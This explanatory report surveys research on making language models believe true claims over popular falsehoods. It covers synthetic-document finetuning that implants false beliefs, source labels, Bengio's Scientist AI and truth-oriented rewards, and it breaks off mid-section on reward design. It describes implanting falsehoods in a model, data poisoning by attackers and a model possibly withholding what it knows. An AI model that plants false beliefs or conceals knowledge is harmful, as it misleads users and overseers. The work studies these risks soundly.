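Slocum and colleagues looked for signs of implicit meta-learning in synthetic document finetuning, which had made Llama 3.3 70B treat most implanted falsehoods as true. To vary how credible the documents seemed, they replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones or believable fictional ones, or removed all such names. None of these changes made a difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken the beliefs on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

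These documents all supported the same claim, but a preference for credible sources may show up only when a model has to choose between conflicting accounts, as in the experiments on formal style.

The researchers then put explicit warnings at the top of every document. In the shortest, they called the text "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" and explained that it was meant to make models believe something false. They also tried longer, more conspicuous warnings, and in some experiments they used invented conversations between a user and an assistant instead of documents.

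| Text added to the training examples | Format | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Short warning that the document is false | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Warning with a summary that identifies the false parts | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Warning before the user's question or the assistant's answer | Conversations | Weaker for egregious claims only |
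| Summary of the false claims, with an instruction to pretend they are true | Documents | Prevented for egregious claims, and weaker for others on one demanding test |
| The same instruction as a system prompt | Conversations | Prevented for all types of claim |

The egregious claims included an inverse cube law of gravity. Even prominent warnings had little or no effect for subtler technical errors and plausible events. In the demanding test in the fifth row, the model was given a complete true account and a complete false account of a subject and had to say which was more likely to be right.

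When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and recognised the content as false. The original Llama model also rated many of the documents without warnings as obviously synthetic, yet still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning before using that technique to implant the false claims, and it believed them just as firmly as without this training.

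In conversations, the instruction to pretend was the only measure that reliably prevented models from believing the false claims. After the researchers removed this instruction for testing, the models answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The model may also have had less to learn, because the system prompt contained the false claims and an instruction to answer accordingly. It could therefore predict many of the assistant's replies from the prompt without changing what it would say elsewhere.

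### Why tags worked and warnings did not

A tag in the first experiment carried information about other documents. Suppose half of all definitions are correct, and a tag has probability α of correctly indicating whether a definition is true. The tag then supplies one bit minus the binary entropy of α about each definition. This is 1 bit when the tag is always right, 0.71 bits at 95% accuracy and nothing at 50%. A model that uses the tag can better predict the answers to related questions, at least until it has memorised those answers.

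The warnings did not help the model predict the text. Every synthetic document about cakes gave the baking temperature as 450 °F, with or without a warning at the top, so the model had to predict "450" in each case. The web pages in the training mixture were ordinary text, with no passages added to contradict the claim. A model that learned 450 °F as the true temperature therefore had no higher loss than one that learned that documents with this warning give 450 °F but the true temperature is 350 °F. Nothing in the training favoured the second lesson, which is more complicated.

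This explanation is an inference from the design of the two studies, and neither tested it. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage didn't help to predict anything either, but the first stage had already shaped how the model responded to them. Llama's pretraining data presumably included many statements labelled "false", so the explanation holds only if their influence was too weak, or they were too unlike the warnings, to have the same effect. The partial result with "is" and "is not" suggests that this is possible.

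The amount of training text might also explain the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model one short definition per alias, which it saw ten times, and measured a small gap between two tags. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents per claim. So much repetition could hide a modest effect of the warnings by pushing belief close to its maximum. The exception for egregious claims fits this account, because those beliefs were weaker to begin with, so warnings could lower them more easily. It also fits the first explanation, since the word "false" was consistent with much of what the model had already learned about these claims.

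A later experiment shows that a label can strongly affect a model when the label helps predict the text. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, each with a tag at the top that stated the fact. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model answered as if the fact were true, without mentioning the tag, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Because the tag contained the claim and was still in the prompt during the test, the result shows how models use labels in the prompt, but not that a label changes what a model stores.

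Developers can also change the gradients directly instead of relying on a written warning. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) introduces a trained module that edits the gradients during finetuning so that the model's updates reflect a chosen attitude to the text, such as treating it as fiction. Developers have to train the module once for each attitude and base model, and can then use it on new documents.

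### A test of the explanation

An experiment could combine the two designs by giving warnings a track record. In the first stage, a model would train on synthetic documents about 200 invented claims, half of them with a warning that they are false. The training text would also include ordinary documents, without warnings, that confirm half of the claims and contradict the other half. There would be three versions:

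- *Accurate warnings:* the ordinary documents contradict the claims with warnings and confirm the rest.
- *Random warnings:* the ordinary documents contradict half of each group.
- *Reversed warnings:* the ordinary documents confirm the claims with warnings and contradict the rest.

In the second stage, all three models would train on documents about new claims, half of them with warnings, and would see no other text on the subject. About 2,000 documents per claim would be sensible, because Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs typically emerge between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The researchers would then ask the models about the new claims without showing any warnings.

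If warnings fail because they predict nothing, they should weaken belief in the new claims after the first version and have little effect after the second. If they still have no effect after the first version, either the explanation is wrong or the first stage was too short for the model to learn what the warnings predict. If they work equally well after both, seeing contradictions of any kind may be enough to make a model less likely to believe text with a warning. The reversed version would test whether the word "false" has any effect of its own. A model that had learned only how well warnings agree with other text should believe the new claims *more* when a warning says they are false.

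## Does labelling pretraining text with its source improve accuracy?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings as tags in their finetuning experiments, but most web text already has a natural tag, its URL. Developers usually discard the URL before pretraining. In some experiments, models trained with the URL in front of each document reached the same test scores with 33% to 40% less text. Much of this gain seems to come from grouping similar documents. These experiments didn't test whether the URL helps a model reject a false claim that many poor sources repeat.

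### Protecting facts from junk

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), a study of how many facts a model can store, supports this idea. The researchers trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared 100 times. When they made these biographies only an eighth of the training text and filled the rest with junk, the models stored up to 20 times less information about the invented people. When they also put the same special symbol at the start of every useful biography, the models stored half as much as they had without the junk. Nothing in the training text explained what the symbol meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compared it to putting Wikipedia's address at the start of its articles.

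The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the same person rarely appeared twice. It took up space that the models could have used for the useful facts. Junk that kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people did no damage, even without the symbol. A popular misconception is also repetitive, so it should take up little space. It does harm by contradicting the truth, but the junk in this experiment never contradicted the useful facts.

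### Adding web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested real web addresses. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name before each document and calculated the loss only on the document. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. Without this second stage, a model averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when it was given no names, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

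With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments). An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The gain was 0.2 to 1.0 points for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single training run, but the average varied by only about 0.1 points when the researchers repeated the last tenth of one run with different data. Developers have since used such labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model pretrained with the type, language, domain and source of each document placed before its text.

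Gao and colleagues also put a web address before the questions at test time. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the score without worked examples was 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of FactMonster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. (The paper's introduction attributes the 6-point gain to an invented quiz site, but its results list FactMonster, which is real.) When prompts included five worked examples, invented addresses suited to each test raised the average across ten tests by only 0.5 points. The trivia site's address may therefore have helped mostly by indicating that a question and a short answer would follow, which worked examples also show.

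### Grouping or reliability?

To find out what the labels contribute, Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string. The average stayed at 56.7%, so the benefit didn't depend on what a site's name reveals about its reputation. A model could still learn which strings mark reliable text, as models did with the tags in the finetuning experiments. But labels that gave only a document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6%. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help by grouping documents. They leave open whether a model then learns more from the better groups or just organises what it learns more clearly.

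Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared different labels using a model of 1.5 billion parameters. With full page addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores for each document's educational value, rounded to whole numbers, gave no speed-up, though a quality score should be especially helpful if models use labels to favour better documents. Addresses helped only when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%); without examples, the difference was 0.2 points. The researchers also failed to reproduce the gains from Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, possibly because they used different training text and a different test suite.

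*Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), revised the result for quality scores by using two-digit scores instead of rounded ones. The two-digit scores reduced the amount of training text needed by about as much as addresses did. The rounded scores may have been too coarse, since they had only three values because the dataset excluded documents that scored below 3 out of 5. Probes also predicted a document's quality more accurately from models trained with addresses or two-digit scores than from an ordinary model.

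"Quality" here means educational value as estimated by a classifier, and a clear, well-organised page can still be inaccurate. The filtering also removed many of the poor documents that a label might have helped a model to discount. Part of the benefit of including a web address is unrelated to the source, because the end of the address often summarises the page. Labelling pages with only the site name gave an average score of 47.2%, and using only the rest of the address gave 46.9%, compared with 47.7% for the full address and 46.7% for no label.

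### Results on popular misconceptions

Gao and colleagues used ten tests, including TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. Labels raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score by 2.2 to 7.5 points, depending on which of three collections of web text it had trained on. At the other three model sizes, labels lowered the score by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The test is small enough that a score near 37% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

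Even a real improvement on TruthfulQA would be hard to interpret, because a model can score higher by having learned less, including fewer misconceptions. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% after a tenth of its training and 35.2% at the end, although its average over all ten tests rose by 7 points. Among the models trained on different mixtures of labelled and unlabelled text, the one that had labels throughout training scored highest on TruthfulQA, at 41.0%, but had the lowest average.

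### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

Most users don't put a source label before their questions, so a model has to work out from the prompt alone what kind of text it is continuing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this problem with artificial grammars. A program generated strings of symbols by applying rules at five levels, choosing between two sets of rules at each level, which gives 32 possible grammars. In training, half of the strings had labels identifying the rules used at the first one, three or five levels. The models then had to complete new, unlabelled strings.

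| Levels labelled in training | 5 symbols in prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The figures are the percentage of completions that were grammatical. With short prompts, detailed labels greatly reduced this percentage. With longer prompts, labels for one or three levels increased it slightly, while labels for all five levels made little difference.

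Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. Applied to sources instead of grammars, the formula is

P(answer | prompt) = sum over sources of P(source | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, source)

Labels make it easier for a model to learn to predict text from a given source, because they identify the source. But they also give the model less training in inferring the source from the text. Probes supported this explanation. After five symbols, they could identify the grammar only at about chance level in models trained with three or five labels, though the gap with the unlabelled model had largely disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols. Weaker inference from short text may also be why Fan and colleagues' address labels helped only when the prompt contained worked examples.

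The formula also shows why labels needn't make answers more accurate, even for a model that infers sources perfectly. In the earlier example of careful writers and broken mirrors, such a model would still give the true answer to a bare question a probability of only 30%, because that is how often the text gives it. Labels could improve answers to bare questions only if they changed how much the model learns from each source, as the tags did in finetuning.

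### Questions whose answer depends on place

Supplying a label at test time is more natural when the right answer depends on the user's situation. The question "Which agency releases census numbers?" has a different answer in each country, and a model trained on all of them may give the most common one everywhere. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained models on news articles with or without each article's address, country and continent. They then asked the models 1,700 such questions, each for two places with different answers. A model passed only if its scores shifted towards the right answer in both places.

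Labels raised the pass rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% for those with 3 billion. All of these models had the country and continent in the prompt, so the gain comes from pretraining. Model size had a much larger effect. In a separate test of how well the models predicted news text, the address alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full label. Even with labels, models trained without articles from one continent predicted that continent's news poorly.

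Answering these questions is easier than choosing between a truth and a popular falsehood, because each answer is true in its own place and the prompt names the place. A model only has to keep the two sets of facts apart, without having to identify which source is reliable.

### Recalling where a fact came from

If the prompt has no label, a model could still discount poor sources by recalling where it learned each claim. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, showed that training can produce this kind of recall. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 documents about invented people, with a unique identifier for each document. They then finetuned it on half of the documents to answer questions and cite the right document, and tested it on the other half.

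When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of citation was right for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. The model did poorly when the identifier appeared only at the beginning or end of each document, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole document instead of to individual facts. It did better with a single identifier at the end if it also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Labels for citation thus need a different position from labels for prediction, because an identifier after a fact trains the model to go from the fact to its source, while an address at the start of a document can influence only the text that follows.

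Every fact appeared in only one document (apart from reordered copies), so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources. Besides naming a source, the model would need an estimate of that source's reliability and a reason to use that estimate before its accuracy could improve.

### When unreliable sources are in the majority

To test directly whether source labels improve accuracy, researchers could train models from scratch on pages from invented websites, all written in the same style so that only the label identifies the site. For each test claim, one page from a reliable site would give the true answer and four pages from unreliable sites would give the same false one. A model that only matched how often each answer appeared in training would give the true answer 20% of the time.

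The model would also need a way to judge each site's accuracy without relying on a majority vote, because the unreliable sites agree with one another and would otherwise seem accurate. One solution is to add arithmetic to every site, with mostly correct sums on the reliable sites and many random mistakes on the others. Enough of the sums overall would have to be correct for the model to learn arithmetic, which it could then use to judge each site.

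One model would train with the correct site labels, another with the same labels shuffled at random and a third with none. As in MAPLE, the researchers would vary the label at test time too, using sites that had never mentioned the claim so that the model could not just recall their pages. The probability that a model gives the true answer would depend on what it had learned:

| What the model has learned | No label in prompt | Reliable site's label | Unreliable site's label |
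|---|---|---|---|
| How common each answer is | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Which sites make similar claims | 20% | High | Low |
| Which sites to believe | Above 20% | High | Low |

The column without a label matters most because it matches ordinary use. A score above 20% there would be evidence that labels help only if models trained with shuffled labels or no labels scored lower. The experiment should also vary the number of false pages, because Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse a model's preference between sources in a prompt. With 16 false pages for each true one, the baseline falls to 6%, but if a model has learned which sites are reliable, its confidence in the true answer should fall much less.

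Labels might fail this test because the model still has to predict the false claim as a plain assertion. Rewriting the page to record who said what would give the model a true statement to learn from instead.

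## Can a model be trained to treat text as testimony?

Even if a corpus recorded only who said what, a model would still have to work out which claims to believe. It could partly do this by comparing the sources. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers without knowing any of the right answers. Their example used anaesthetists who had each graded the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic.

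The method treats the right answers as latent variables. It first guesses them, for example by majority vote, and uses the guesses to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the better observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

### What agreement alone can reveal

With three sources and yes/no questions, simple algebra is enough. For example, an almanac, a newspaper and a blog might all answer a long series of questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". Each source is as accurate when the correct answer is "yes" as when it is "no", and makes its mistakes independently of the others. The almanac and the newspaper agree 74% of the time, the almanac and the blog 66%, and the newspaper and the blog 62%.

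Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The algebra is easier with a source's *edge*, which is twice its accuracy minus 1. The edge is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The formula then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = edge of one source × edge of the other

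The three agreement rates therefore give three products:

- almanac × newspaper = 0.48
- almanac × blog = 0.32
- newspaper × blog = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the almanac's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The edge is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the newspaper's edge is 0.6 and the blog's is 0.4, so the sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Two sources would not be enough, because 74% agreement fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%.

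These figures are useful when the sources disagree. Suppose the almanac answers "yes" and the other two answer "no". Counting votes gives "yes" a probability of 33%. Weighting each answer by its source's accuracy gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for "no", so the probability of "yes" is 49%.

### The mirror image

If the almanac's edge is −0.8, the other two edges are also negative, and the sources are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. This solution swaps true and false on every question. It gives every pattern of answers the same probability as the first solution does, so asking more questions cannot show which one is correct.

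A few verified answers can distinguish between the two solutions. If someone checks one question and finds that all three sources were right, that result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under the first solution and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 under the second. A single check therefore favours the first solution by 84 to 1, as long as the sources are as reliable on questions people can check as on the rest.

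The alternative is to assume that one of the sources is better than chance. The other two must then also be better than chance, because all three products are positive. Starting Dawid and Skene's method from a majority vote has much the same effect. The assumption is sensible for everyday facts. But on a list of popular misconceptions, most sources could be wrong more than half the time, and the method would then swap the true and false labels.

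### What copying does

Copying breaks the calculation because it creates agreement that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose the blog copies the newspaper on some questions and answers the rest itself. The table compares each source's actual accuracy with its calculated accuracy.

| Blog copies the newspaper | Almanac: actual, estimated | Newspaper: actual, estimated | Blog: actual, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
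| Never | 90%, 90% | 80%, 80% | 70%, 70% |
| On half of the questions | 90%, 78% | 80%, 93% | 75%, 86% |
| Always | 90%, 74% | 80%, 100% | 80%, 100% |

When the blog copies half of its answers, the best source appears to be the worst. When it copies all of them, the newspaper and the blog appear infallible, and the calculation counts every disagreement with them as an error in the almanac. Three agreement rates can't reveal the problem, because they are just enough to determine three accuracies. A fourth independent source would give six rates for four accuracies, and copying between two of the sources would then make the rates inconsistent.

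More sources don't help if all of them follow accepted opinion. If the almanac gave the accepted answer 90% of the time, the newspaper 80% and the blog 70%, whatever the facts, they would agree with one another exactly as often as in the original example. The calculation would return the same three figures, but they would measure how closely each source follows accepted opinion. Coherent errors cause the same problem, and only evidence from outside the sources can resolve it.

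### Turning text into records

Scientist AI is a proposal to build this distinction between claims and facts into a model's training data. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a system that would explain the world instead of imitating or pleasing people. Bengio then founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design.

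The first stage is *contextualisation*, which turns all the training text into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proved statement. A communication act is a record that someone said something, with the source, the place of publication and the date. Everything that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual observation becomes a communication act. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) treats even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

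| Original text | Record for training | What the model has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A program's output for 37 + 15 | 37 + 15 = 52 | Nothing further |
| "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" | A named website published this claim on a certain date | Whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck |
| "Red is the best colour" | A named person said this | Whether that person prefers red |

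Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, use the example of Ptolemy to explain the purpose of contextualised text. It is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. They also imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would learn to repeat the sentence, and more copies would make it more likely to do so. They argue that if the text were contextualised, each copy would mainly teach the model about the people who make the claim.

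The line between the two kinds of record is less clear than the definitions suggest. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* includes among its examples of factual statements the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 and the claim that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. The smoking claim is a conclusion from many studies, and most measurements enter a corpus only because someone reported them. Whoever designs the contextualisation therefore has to decide which reports to accept as fact. These accepted facts serve the same purpose as the verified answer in the three-source example, so the whole system depends on choosing them well.

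### The Predictor and the Explainer

The *Predictor* is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true, instead of the probability of the next word. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor might return 0.05.

The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*. Calculating it would require starting with a prior probability for every possible causal explanation of the world, higher for those with short descriptions, and updating these probabilities on all the records. This calculation is far too large to carry out, so the Predictor learns to approximate the result. It would start from random parameters, because a pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people.

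Users could ask the Predictor what someone would write in a certain situation and get roughly what a language model would produce. They could also ask whether something is true, in which case they should get the system's own estimate.

The *Explainer*, a second model, proposes statements that might account for a record. If a reviewer wrote that a drug works, the Explainer might propose that the drug does work, or that the reviewer owns shares in the company that makes it. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is. For difficult questions, the system can sample several sets of explanations and average the resulting answers. Whenever a record contains a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations.

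This rule is what allows the model to learn about facts from records of what people said. For a claim x,

P(source writes x) = P(x is true) × P(source writes x, if true) + P(x is false) × P(source writes x, if false)

Suppose the model gives x a 50% probability, and expects a careful source to write x 80% of the time if x is true and 10% of the time if x is false. The model then gives a 45% probability to a record in which the source writes x. If the model raised its probability for x to 90%, the probability of that record would rise to 73%. Training on the record raises the record's probability, so it pushes the model towards believing x.

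By contrast, if 70% of writers would repeat the superstition about mirrors whether or not it was true, the record has a probability of 70% either way. Seeing it, even a thousand times, gives no reason to change the probability the model gives the superstition. A model that accounted for why people make a claim could therefore ignore a very common falsehood, which frequency matching can't do. It could also discount a second report of the same claim, because one outlet may have copied the other.

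### What makes "true" mean true?

The formula also gives the record a probability of 73% if true and false are swapped, so that the model gives x a probability of 10% and gives the source an 80% chance of writing a claim that is false and a 10% chance of writing one that is true. What the model labels "true" would then be false. A more likely failure is that "x is true" comes to mean "people accept x", since accepted opinion also explains much of what people write. When an audience member asked which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the latent variables might drift in this way. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out.

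Bengio and colleagues expect the rest of the data to determine what a variable means. The words that express a claim also appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a single variable has to fit all of them. A variable with a hidden second meaning would need a longer description, so training should favour the ordinary meaning. They also argue that facts usually explain claims better than other claims do. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain reports from many laboratories in many languages.

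This argument is convincing for subjects where people have checked their claims against the world, but weaker for widely shared errors. Accepted opinion also survives translation and is mostly self-consistent, and Krestnikov's experiments gave little sign that training favors a true rule over an equally simple false one. To recognize a popular falsehood, the model would need either factual records that conflict with it or a good understanding of why people repeat it.

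### Objections and replies

A related objection is that almost all text outside mathematics and formal science is testimony, so the model might rarely see the factual form in subjects such as history or politics and never learn to use it there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the rule for the Explainer gives the model practice in every subject, because the model has to estimate the truth of each claim it reads. They add that the model would learn the factual form from scientific measurements and could then extend it to new subjects, as language models already do with familiar words in new combinations. But the model can practice estimating without getting feedback on whether its estimates are right. Bengio and colleagues present the extension to new subjects as an assumption that experiments would need to check.

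Other claims are contested, and philosophers disagree about whether some of them can be true or false. Contextualised training data can stay neutral on this, because everyone can accept the record "a named person said that torture is wrong", whatever they think about moral truth. But this doesn't settle how the model should answer a user who asks whether torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truths, and they limit their case for accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false.

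Scientific consensus is sometimes wrong, and a system that accepted it as fact would repeat its errors, so the design treats published theories as communication acts. The model can give each rival theory a probability based on how well it fits the direct observations. Its conclusions could then differ from the consensus, but only where it has observations that count against the consensus. Many observations reach the corpus through the same scientists' papers, so the outcome again depends on which reports the designers accept as measurements. LawZero's example about smoking also shows how easily a well-established conclusion could enter the data as a fact.

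Someone could also plant false claims in the training data. A planted page would be evidence only that a certain source published it, and the claim being true would be just one possible explanation for the page. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection, but not against an attacker who distorts the data on a large scale or tampers with the contextualisation.

### What the proofs cover

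Bengio and colleagues separate the results they prove from the claims they argue for informally, and much of the case for accuracy is informal. One proved result is that, with enough computation, overconfident answers from the Predictor become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask. An answer counts as overconfident here if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the exact posterior would be below 90%.

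The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, namely that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all of these questions. Once the error is below five percentage points, a gap of more than five points is impossible. Experiments would have to test whether a real network converges this way.

A second result concerns statements that someone with unlimited computing power could prove or refute from the data. As data and computation increase, the Predictor can come to classify these statements as well as the posterior would in the limit of unlimited data. For this to happen, the system must be able to express a correct causal model of the world, and the data must eventually reveal as much about that model as observation could. Most interesting statements can't be proved or refuted this way, and for them the Predictor can at best report the posterior probability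 accurately.

The posterior can be wrong if the data are inadequate or the prior is poor, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-source example, if the prior treats the two mirror-image solutions equally and the data contain no verified answers, the posterior gives every "yes" a probability of 50%, however many questions the sources have answered. A perfect Predictor would also report 50%. That would match the posterior but not help anyone tell which answers are true, and more computation would not improve it.

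The main theorem is about safety. It limits the chance that training produces a Predictor whose answers would cause serious harm even after a safety filter has checked them:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks with similar losses, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were ten, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 100,000. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, partly because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, so we can't use it to judge whether the Predictor would treat a popular falsehood as true.

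They also acknowledge that the network might represent something internally that it never puts into words. Bengio says in the talk that the system might withhold knowledge, but that with enough data and computation, users could trust its confident answers.

### What is still missing

The largest practical gap is contextualisation, for which Bengio and colleagues list requirements but give no algorithm. A working version would have to identify who is making each claim, including in quotations, fiction and pages without a named author. It would also need to preserve the signs that one page copied another, because copying can reverse the ranking of sources, as the three-source example shows.

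LawZero doesn't appear to have published any experiments on contextualisation. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that they were testing each component at increasing scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal paper in July, described that paper as a case that rests on assumptions and mentioned experiments only as proposals. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental paper, which found that language models can detect disturbances to their own activations. The page omits the July paper, so it may omit other results too. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

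Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests, including pairs of questions that differ only in form. One question might be whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and the other whether a horoscope column would say that it does. A model that gave both the same probability would not have learned the difference between a claim being true and a source stating it. Other tests would check whether answers stay the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a claim. They also suggest finetuning an existing language model on contextualised data as an experiment that needs less compute, although they don't intend to build the real system this way.

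The closest evidence so far comes from Slocum and colleagues, who put warnings before text that still stated the false claim as fact. The warnings failed. Contextualisation would change the text itself, and the rule for the Explainer would make the model estimate whether the claim is true. But the failure suggests that new wording alone, with ordinary next-word prediction, might not be enough.

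## Which rewards favour truth over agreement?

Developers can also leave the training text unchanged and change what they reward afterwards. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. Unlike the pretraining loss, a score can depend on whether an answer is true, but only as far as the grader can tell. The table shows how a model could still repeat the superstition about broken mirrors under each of five kinds of grading.

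| Signal | What decides the score | How the superstition could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person's opinion of the answer | The person believes it |
| Reference answers | A match with a stored answer or document | The writer of the reference believed it |
| Machine-checked answers | The result of a computation or test | No program can test it |
| Later events | A record of what happened | Believers write the record, or nobody keeps one |
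| The model's own consistency | How well its answers fit together | It fits the model's other answers about luck |

### Human approval

In the most familiar method, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, trained to predict their choices, supplies the reward. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this method rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. It also rewards any mistake that most raters share.

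In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) studied a task that people do badly. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and tried to pick the man's. They were right on 60% of the test pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 80% after training on the correct labels, but did much worse when its prompt contained the annotators' labels instead. Those labels were perfectly consistent with one another, but only 53.8% were right.

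### Reference answers and "I don't know"

Many training sets pair each question with a stored answer, and the grader gives 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is never the best response under this rule, because a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who want high scores on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

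Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, so a model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain.

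*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a simpler rule with a grader that uses retrieved documents. The grader gave 1 point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The original model rarely abstained, so these figures imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 78% to 27% of all questions, while correct ones fell from about 22% to 18%. Accuracy rose because the model abstained on many questions it would have got wrong, not because it had learned more facts. A model that always abstained would also get full marks under this rule, so something other than the rule must have kept this model answering some questions.

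### The Brier score

A model can also give an answer together with the probability that it is right. To train this, developers need a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they actually hold. One such rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the answer is right with probability p, then

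expected Brier score = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest when the model's reported confidence equals the probability that its answer is right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this with the usual point for a correct answer:

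reward = correct − (q − correct)²

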